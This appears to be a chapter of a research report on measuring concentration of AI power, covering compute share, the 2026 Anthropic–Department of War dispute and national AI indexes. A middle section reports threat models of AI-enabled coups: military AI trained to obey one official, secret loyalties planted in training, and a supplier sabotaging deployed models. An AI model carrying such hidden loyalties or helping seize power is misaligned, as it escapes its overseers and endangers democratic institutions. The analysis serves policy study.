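Research on industrial robots suggests that the number of machines is a poor guide to their effects on workers. According to the studies that *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* reviews, robots lowered employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany, total local employment did not fall in the same way, because service jobs made up for lost factory jobs. In Japan, cheaper robots led firms to expand production and employ more people.

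### Organisations that can change how they work

Ding's theory of diffusion concerns whole economies, but single organisations also differ in how well they can use a new technology. The Chinese security agencies changed their equipment and staffing as well as their software. After unrest they bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the detailed images facial recognition needs. Agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer police officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. A police force with the same software but poor cameras, and nobody to act on a match, would have gained much less control.

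Organisations usually change more slowly than stocks of chips grow. The American military vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. At recent growth rates, the world's AI compute increases about sixfold in that time. A company could therefore multiply its compute several times before a ministry approved its product.

Leaders of an organisation can speed up the adoption of an AI system because they can order their staff to use it, while an outside supplier has to rely on persuasion. The same authority lets leaders remove a system.

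### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A government can ban a supplier, force a company to sell, or arrest people, and it has police and soldiers to enforce its orders. In 2026 Anthropic, which had the third-largest stock of compute among American frontier developers, came into open conflict with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

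The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began, mostly from facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the law did not yet account for what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own.

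On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut out suppliers who might enable spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

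The ban on contractors was a more serious threat to Anthropic than the loss of its agreement with the government. The agreement was worth about $100 million a year, roughly 1% of the company's annualised revenue at the start of 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The government's leverage came more from its authority over Anthropic's other customers than from its own spending.

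Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and she blocked the broader measures. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, so the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

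MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority of the appeals judges thought Anthropic could use training to enforce its restrictions, so a weapons system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that was open about its safety limits. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree.

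Hegseth's threat did not make Anthropic accept his terms by the deadline, so by Dahl's measure he lacked power over the company in that matter. But Anthropic could not keep its military business on its own terms. Its compute probably helped it only indirectly, by supporting a commercial business large enough to survive the loss. The courts also limited what the executive could do, so a company facing a government without independent courts might have fared much worse.

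Anthropic's compute kept growing while the exclusion was in force. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the company's monthly payments to SpaceX for computing were due to more than double, to about $3.1 billion, by December 2026, and that it raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Someone tracking only chips and money would have thought the company was growing stronger and missed that it had been shut out of an important part of the state.

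A larger lead in capability might not have protected Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors, and the department had commissioned models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. If Claude had been irreplaceable, excluding it would have hurt the department more, but the department would also have had a stronger reason to compel Anthropic to supply it.

The two sides also disagreed about who was trying to exercise power over whom. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, welcomed the appeals ruling because it meant no private company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic had said in March that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Both descriptions are partly true, since a supplier's conditions limit what an army can do with a product, but the army can usually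 refuse them and buy elsewhere.

### Taking control from inside an institution

In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could help heads of state, military commanders and AI company executives seize much more power than they already have. These leaders now depend on many people who can refuse an order, leak a plan or resign. If AI systems did those people's work and obeyed only the leader, most of these obstacles would disappear.

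Hadshar describes how a military could train its AI systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, and that official could then order them to stage a coup. Somebody could also give the systems a secret loyalty during training, so that they behaved normally until the coup. Hidden loyalties would be especially hard to find if one company's AI was far more advanced than anything outsiders could use to test it. The force needn't be large, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

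A simple calculation shows why replacing people matters so much. Suppose a takeover needs $n$ groups to cooperate, such as army units, police forces and ministries, and each independently agrees with probability $q$. The chance that all of them agree is

$$P(\text{all cooperate}) = q^n$$

If plotters need all 20 groups to agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, they would succeed about 1% of the time. If AI replaced 15 of the groups, their chance would rise to about 33%. Real groups don't decide independently, because officers tend to join the side they expect to win. This makes success more likely at the start than this calculation implies, but one visible refusal can also make the whole attempt fail.

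The argument relies on scenarios, since nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that armies may well insist on safeguards before they rely on autonomous systems, but she worries that competition between great powers could rush armies into using these systems. The risk therefore depends largely on whether armies can reliably limit who may command the systems, and detect hidden loyalties in them, before they replace many soldiers.

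Both sides in the Anthropic dispute raised a version of this worry. The company refused to support mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the tools a leader would need to rule without much human cooperation. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for concentrated power. The department argued that a supplier might interfere with military systems to serve its own ends, which resembles a secret loyalty to a company. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, but a future supplier could have the motive and ability to do so.

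### Could very capable AI replace cooperation?

The coup argument can also support using compute share as a proxy for power. If AI can replace soldiers, officials and engineers, an actor with enough capable AI may not need an existing institution. It could use its AI workers to write software, run companies, win lawsuits, persuade voters and perhaps break into an opponent's systems. It could then use AI to gain the four advantages that actors now need in addition to capable AI, which would make compute share a better proxy.

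Stead and Hobbs explain that AI could change politics deeply by weakening several checks on power at once. Rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and company bosses have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people have had leverage because others needed their labour, spending and military service. Hadshar adds a slower route through taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content.

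Some kinds of cooperation are harder for AI to replace than others. AI can do the work of an accountant, but an army obeys a general partly because the law and its own members recognise the general's rank. A company with a million AI lawyers could prepare excellent cases but could not issue a court order. It would have to persuade or corrupt a judge, or become strong enough to ignore the court. Ignoring the court requires control of force, and for now states decide which AI systems go into their weapons and police forces.

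Once a state has installed such systems, a small group might be able to rule through them with little human help. Power would then depend mainly on who commands the systems, which might run on a small part of the country's compute. An AI company with 30% of the world's chips could have less control over the government than an official who commanded the army's AI, running on 0.1% of them. The reply is strongest for an actor so far ahead that it could overpower a state's defences or secretly build its own force. Hadshar considers this possible after a very rapid acceleration of AI progress, though she admits it sounds like science fiction.

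### False alarms and missed alarms

Write an actor's power in one particular matter, such as its power to get a law changed, as

$$P = \kappa s$$

where $s$ is its share of compute and $\kappa$ is a conversion factor that reflects its data, customers, organisation and authority. The equation is far too simple to measure anyone's power, but it shows what a watchdog misses by tracking only $s$. The table applies it to three invented cases.

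| Case | Change in share | Change in conversion factor | Change in power | Result of watching share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer doubles its share and keeps its political standing | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 | Correct alarm |
| A developer doubles its share but loses its government contracts | ×2 | ×0.4 | ×0.8 | False alarm |
| A minister takes sole command of the army's existing AI | ×1 | ×5 | ×5 | Missed alarm |

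False alarms could be very common, because companies buy chips for many ordinary reasons while attempts to seize power are rare. Suppose a watchdog examines 2,000 cases, of which 10 are real attempts, and its alarm goes off in half of the real attempts and 10% of the innocent cases. That would produce 5 correct alarms and 199 false ones, so only about one alarm in 41 would be real.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attempts that involve a gradual build-up of chips. No threshold would catch the minister, because the minister's compute doesn't change.

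The watchdog might also assign the compute to the wrong actor. If it recorded the army's chips under the minister's name once the minister took command, the minister's share would jump and set off the alarm. But the watchdog would already have to know who commanded the systems, which is what it was using the measure to find out.

Failing to detect a seizure of control is probably more dangerous than raising a false alarm, which may put an innocent company through an inquiry and some delay. If the seizure goes undetected, the people who took control may have months to replace the officials, judges and officers who could have removed them.

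## Measures proposed to supplement compute share

Compute share would miss a minister who takes command of an army's AI, and it would raise false alarms about many companies that are only buying chips. Other measures could correct some of these errors. Organizations already publish a few of them regularly, but an analyst would have to piece together the rest from leaks, contracts and company announcements.

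| Measure | What it adds to compute share | Who publishes it, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by use | Separates frontier research from search, advertising and cloud rental | Epoch AI, in year-end estimates |
| Effective compute | Credits better methods and data | Nobody regularly; occasional studies |
| Capability lead in months | Compares what developers achieved with their chips | Epoch AI, as models appear; Stanford, once a year |
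| Gap between internal and released models | Covers models that outsiders can't yet test | Nobody regularly; developers sometimes disclose it |
| Automation of AI research | Warns that a lead may start to compound | Anthropic and OpenAI, each on its own scale |
| Movement of researchers | Tracks know-how that moves without chips | Stanford, once a year |
| Shares of revenue and usage | Indicates who depends on whose AI | Listed companies, every quarter; press reports for others |
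| Adoption across an economy | Indicates whether people use the AI available to them | Microsoft, every six months |
| Command over state functions | Identifies who can give orders to a government's AI | Nobody |

### Measuring what a developer can do

Breaking compute down by use stops an analyst from crediting Google's frontier laboratory with the chips that run Google's search engine. But outsiders have to guess much of the split, and a company can change it at short notice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) also separates compute by who can access it. A national supercomputer may be open to universities but unsuitable for training large models, a private cluster serves its owner, and a commercial cloud region may have few AI chips. The paper lists documented facilities but doesn't present the list as a national total, because companies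 rarely disclose everything they have.

Effective compute would be a better correction if anybody could measure private efficiency, but published figures are easy to misread. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports a Chinese state research institute's claim that China's leading models are on average 30.4% more compute-efficient than America's. The institute divides a model's score on an intelligence index by its training compute. This ratio favors small models even when their methods are ordinary, because scores rise much more slowly than compute. For example, if the same training method scores 50 with a certain amount of compute and 60 with ten times as much, the smaller run gets more than eight times as many points per unit of compute.

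Measuring the capability lead in months avoids this problem by comparing finished models. The lead includes the effects of secret methods and talented staff, so nobody has to measure them separately. But it doesn't show how many copies of a model each side can run, and the estimated lead depends heavily on the test used. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from about one month to eight months.

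These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can use. If $L$ is the leader's advantage among released models, and $h$ is how long each developer keeps a finished model to itself, then

$$L_{\text{true}} = L + h_{\text{leader}} - h_{\text{rival}}$$

If the leading developer releases its models two months after finishing them and its rival releases its own after two weeks, a seven-month lead in public releases is a lead of eight and a half months in finished models. Developers could report these delays, but each would decide for itself when a model counted as finished. The length of a delay would also not show whether a company was fixing a safety problem or using the model in secret.

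A watchdog could use figures on the automation of AI research to see that a company's lead was about to grow without any new chips. At present, the figures are useful mainly for tracking one company over time, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation on different scales and nobody can convert one to the other.

### Measuring people, customers and governments

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to track monthly how many AI specialists work in the major laboratories and how many move between countries, which would provide figures far sooner than existing sources do. Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% after 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply that for every 100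 arrivals in 2017, there were 55 a year before the end of the period and 11 at the end.

Such a sudden fall deserves attention, but it may partly reflect a change in the data, such as people taking longer to update their online profiles. The fall is also only in new arrivals, and a country that attracts few newcomers still has the researchers who came earlier. A watchdog can't learn from a head count whether the few people who understand a critical technique have just left.

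Shares of revenue and usage come closer to measuring power in Dahl's sense, because customers who depend on a supplier may give way to its demands. The two shares can rank developers differently. 刘 reports that top Chinese models charge about a quarter as much per token as comparable American ones. If Chinese and American models each processed half the world's tokens at those prices, Chinese developers would earn only 20% of the revenue. Chinese models also have more downloads than American ones, but a developer may earn nothing from a downloaded model and can't switch it off. Neither revenue nor usage measures how hard it would be for customers to leave.

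Measures of adoption address Ding's objection that a technology strengthens a country only when it spreads. Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, reported by Infobae, rank the United Arab Emirates first by share of people using AI, at 64%, followed by Singapore at 61% and Norway at 46%. The United States is outside the top 20, according to International Business Times Australia's *Top 10 Countries With the Best AI Technology in 2026* (2026). A country could lead this ranking while relying entirely on foreign suppliers. The percentages also don't measure the work people do with AI, and they leave out machines such as humanoid robots. China shipped 88.7% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, by the Chinese institute's count.

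Measuring command over state functions would identify a minister who holds power through the government's AI systems but has little compute. An analyst would need to know which ministries and military units rely on AI, whose orders the systems accept, and how many people could still refuse an order. Beraja and colleagues showed that analysts can learn part of this about Chinese police from procurement contracts. But contracts list what an agency bought without identifying who commands it, and governments keep their most important systems secret.

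*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, which rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its indicators include broadband quality and whether the country has an AI strategy. The index covers accountability but not who can give the AI systems orders, which limits its use as a substitute for compute share.

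### National AI indexes

Some organisations combine many indicators into a composite score for each country. Puerta Pereira compared nine AI indexes and found that seven give an overall score, apparently always calculated by averaging or adding up points. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index has 28 indicators, including the reliability of the postal service.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool concentrates more closely on AI. Its publisher, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has presented it as a ranking of power, in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, define vibrancy more broadly, as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. Their 2024 version scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars: research, responsible AI, economy, education,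 diversity, policy, public opinion and infrastructure. A country's score is a weighted average,

$$V = \sum_p w_p S_p$$

where $S_p$ is its score on pillar $p$ and $w_p$ is the pillar's weight. A panel of experts helped to set the weights, and users can change them.

As a supplement to compute share, the tool is flawed because it can miss private clusters of AI chips. Its infrastructure pillar in that version measured the number and speed of supercomputers, internet speed, and exports of semiconductor parts, so private clusters would count only if they appeared in a supercomputer ranking. The data are also old. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended them through 2024, and Stanford HAI promises an update by the end of 2026 in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At recent growth rates, the world's AI compute will have grown almost tenfold between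 the end of 2024 and that update.

India illustrates how the choice of indicators affects a ranking. Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026) reports that India came third in the latest version, with 21.59 points to America's 78.6. The Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) adds that India beat the United States on talent because of its scores for AI skills and hiring. In the 2024 list of indicators, the hiring figure compares one year with the previous one, so a country that is starting to hire AI staff can score higher than one that already employs most of them.

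China's score depends even more on who builds the index. The Chinese institute's index, which covers 46 countries with 41 indicators, gives the United States 78.44 points, almost the same as Stanford's. But it gives China 60.49, compared with Stanford's 36.95. The age of the data doesn't explain this difference, since the institute's gap between the two countries was already only 19.96 points for 2024, less than half of Stanford's 41.65. One likely reason is the choice of financial indicators. Stanford's indicators include private investment. Infobae reports that the American total for 2025 was 23 times China's, but warns that this comparison leaves out much Chinese state funding.

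The institutes may each have calculated their index correctly, but they disagree about which activities matter and how much success in one makes up for failure in another.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

In a weighted average, a rise in one input can offset a fall in any other. If public opinion had a weight of 5% and infrastructure a weight of 20%, a rise of 20 points in public opinion would make up for a fall of 5 points in infrastructure. That might be reasonable in a measure of general activity, but a measure of power would then treat enthusiasm on social media as a substitute for data centres.

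Multiplying the inputs penalises imbalance, because a score near zero on one input pulls the whole result towards zero. Taking the minimum penalises it more, because only the lowest score counts. The next table applies all three methods to invented countries. For multiplication, it uses the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores.

| | Country P | Country Q | Country R |
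|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Energy | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Data | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Talent | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Average | **75** | 71 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 63 | **69** | 60 |
| Minimum | 20 | 45 | **60** |

Each method produces a different top-ranked actor from the same data, and switching from the average to the minimum reverses the whole ranking. Anyone who publishes a composite therefore makes a claim about how AI power works, whether or not they intend to.

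The inputs in this table come from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which holds the weakest-input view. It argues that chips are useless without electricity, that producing a model also requires data, and that people have to build and run the systems. It thinks China may have advantages in energy, data and talent. China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, although American data centres used more than Chinese ones in 2024. American companies also face at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data, compared with around five in China.

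The argument shows that a country needs some of each input, but not that only the scarcest matters once it has some of all four. Good researchers can get more out of scarce chips, and a company with money can commission data. The group also advises the United States to try to lead in every input, but if only the scarcest mattered, the government should put all its effort into that one until another became scarcer.

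Stanford researchers have proposed a composite that multiplies two quantities, one of which is itself a minimum. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, define gross domestic intelligence as

$$\text{GDI} = \text{IPW} \times \min(P_A, P_C)$$

Here IPW is intelligence per watt, the useful output that models and chips produce per unit of power. $P_A$ is the power a country can deliver to AI, and $P_C$ is the power its chips would draw at full capacity. Suppose one country can deliver 20 gigawatts to chips that could draw 30, while another has 50 gigawatts available for chips that could draw only 10. If their chips and models are equally efficient, the first country has 75% of the two countries' chips but only 67% of their usable capacity. Adding chips wouldn't raise the first country's capacity unless it also had more electricity.

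Taking the minimum is more plausible for chips and electricity than for talent or data, because chips can't run without electricity. Dunnmon and colleagues think the United States is short of deliverable electricity and China is short of chips. They propose that the United States use the AI chips in its laptops and phones. They estimate that this would add 30–40% to its capacity for running models and raise GDI two- to fourfold on simple questions. The rest of the increase in GDI, beyond what the added capacity provides, would come from sending simple questions to small models that need less electricity.

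That estimate covers single questions and answers, so it provides little evidence about long tasks like research or hacking. In the study it relies on, small models answered 88.7% of such questions correctly, but the remaining 11.3% may include most of those that matter for power. GDI also adds up capacity across a country regardless of who controls it. If 70 million laptops started running AI for their owners, national GDI would rise, but no company or ministry would necessarily gain influence over anyone.

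Adding components, multiplying them and taking their minimum are special cases of the production function that Whitfill and Wu used for AI research, with elasticities of substitution of infinity, 1 and 0 respectively. Their data couldn't settle how just two inputs, compute and labour, combine in research, so nobody yet knows the right formula for combining eight pillars of national AI activity.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

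Most composites still measure resources. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose one that measures relations between actors instead, based on Dahl's work. For each actor A that influences another actor B, they would record:

- **Bases:** the resources A can draw on, such as data, money or legal authority.
- **Means:** how A uses them, for example by passing a law or withdrawing a service.
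- **Scope:** which of B's actions A can affect.
- **Degree:** how far A can change the probability of each action.

A description of A's power over B also includes the burden on A of exerting influence and the burden on B of complying. In the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, the department's bases of power included its authority over other defence suppliers, its means was the threatened designation, and the scope was Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. The degree of power was low, since Anthropic refused. This description would record a powerful actor failing to get its way on one issue, which a count of chips or contracts can't do.

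Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers send the experts a summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their views until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might hesitate to contradict a famous professor or a technology executive in an open meeting.

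The index has been designed but never computed, and computing it would take a lot of work. Four groups have 12 relations between them, counting each direction separately. The paper suggests that the technology sector could be split into ten actors, which would give 13 actors and 156 relations. With six entries for each relation, the experts would have to agree on 936 entries. Keeping the technology sector as one group would be easier, but the index would then not show whether one company was becoming much more powerful than the others.

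Expert agreement could also be wrong. The Delphi method helps experts pool what they know, but the people who know most about a secret arrangement have a reason to keep quiet. Estimating the degree of A's influence also means judging what B would have done without it, which is as difficult for a panel as for a single analyst.

### An example with three actors

A much simpler composite shows how much can depend on one uncertain number. Suppose actors A, B and C hold 50%, 30% and 20% of compute. They use 40%, 60% and 90% of it for frontier work, and their private efficiencies are 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying the three figures for each actor gives

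$$A = 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.20, \quad B = 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 0.36, \quad C = 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.18$$

The total is 0.74, so their shares of effective frontier compute are about 27%, 49% and 24%. A has the most chips, but B has by far the largest share. The next table changes only B's efficiency.

| B's private efficiency | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
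| 0.5 | 43% | 19% | 38% |
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 42% | 28% |
| 2 | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 4 | 18% | 65% | 16% |

B ranks last if its efficiency is 0.5 and has almost two thirds of the total if its efficiency is 4. It overtakes A at about 1.11, so an error of little more than 10% in B's efficiency could put the wrong actor first. An error of the same size in A's chip count matters much less. If A's compute were 45 units instead of 50, with B's efficiency still at 2, A's share would fall from 27% to 25% and B would still rank first.

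The efficiency figure is also the hardest to observe, and Mertens and colleagues estimated a very wide range for OpenAI. A headline figure of 49% for B would mostly be a guess about efficiency, though it would look like a measurement.

A table of separate indicators would list B's 30% of compute, its 60% frontier use, and an efficiency of, say, 0.5 to 4. Readers could see which number was uncertain and work out the effect of a higher or lower value. They could also use one indicator to check another. If A's and B's best models were equally good, and both had put the same fraction of their frontier compute into them, B's efficiency would be about 1.1, and the assumed figure of 2 would probably be too high. A composite that averaged model quality with effective compute would hide this discrepancy.

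Averaging can also count one advantage several times. A score that combines compute, capability, revenue and talent might count the same chips four times, because compute helps in gaining the other three.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes four measures of a country's power in autonomous AI: its total computing speed, and the number of frontier models it has from the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations. The paper compares this to judging an air force by its number of modern aircraft as well as its total size. It also proposes reporting the fraction of the compute and models that is the country's own. A country that relied on foreign suppliers for 60% of its compute would score 0.4 for compute, a dependence that would not be visible in the total. The measures are only notional so far. They leave out improvements in efficiency, and a count of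 models could overstate the power of a country that trains many mediocre ones.

### One number or a table

A single number has advantages for anyone who has to act on it. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index and the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which became influential partly because they were easy to understand and compare. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. America's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so companies know roughly when to expect scrutiny. A law could set a similar limit for compute, but one based on nine indicators with wide ranges would be much harder to write.

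A table of indicators gives people more room than a single measure does to choose the answer they want. A company under scrutiny could point to its modest revenue while its research accelerated, and a hostile official could pick whichever indicator looked worst. Several of the indicators also rely on companies' own reports, whereas a company that wanted to hide a million chips would have to deceive its suppliers, its electricity company and perhaps its auditors.

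More indicators can mean more false alarms too. Suppose each of nine indicators goes off in 10% of innocent cases, independently of the others. At least one would go off in 61% of those cases:

$$1 - 0.9^9 \approx 0.61$$

A watchdog could require at least three alarms to go off together, which would happen in only about 5% of innocent cases. But it would then ignore the minister, who might set off only one.

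These arguments work well for a simple count but poorly for a composite. Stanford's adjustable weights show openly that judgement is involved, but they also let any government look for the weights that suit it. Fixed weights would prevent that only by making one group's judgement permanent. A composite can also hide which actor leads, which is what a watchdog most needs to know. In the three-actor example, the HHI is nearly the same for raw compute (3,800) and effective frontier compute (about 3,690), although A leads on one and B on the other.

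A regulator could use share of compute to decide which companies to examine, then use a table of nine indicators to decide what to do about them. For example, any company with more than 10% of a country's AI compute might have to report how it divides its chips, how long it keeps finished models to itself and how much of its research AI carries out. The compute threshold would be hard to evade, and the regulator wouldn't have to collect all nine indicators for every small firm. A separate rule would need to require governments to tell their legislatures when command of an important AI system changes hands, because no compute threshold would reveal the change.
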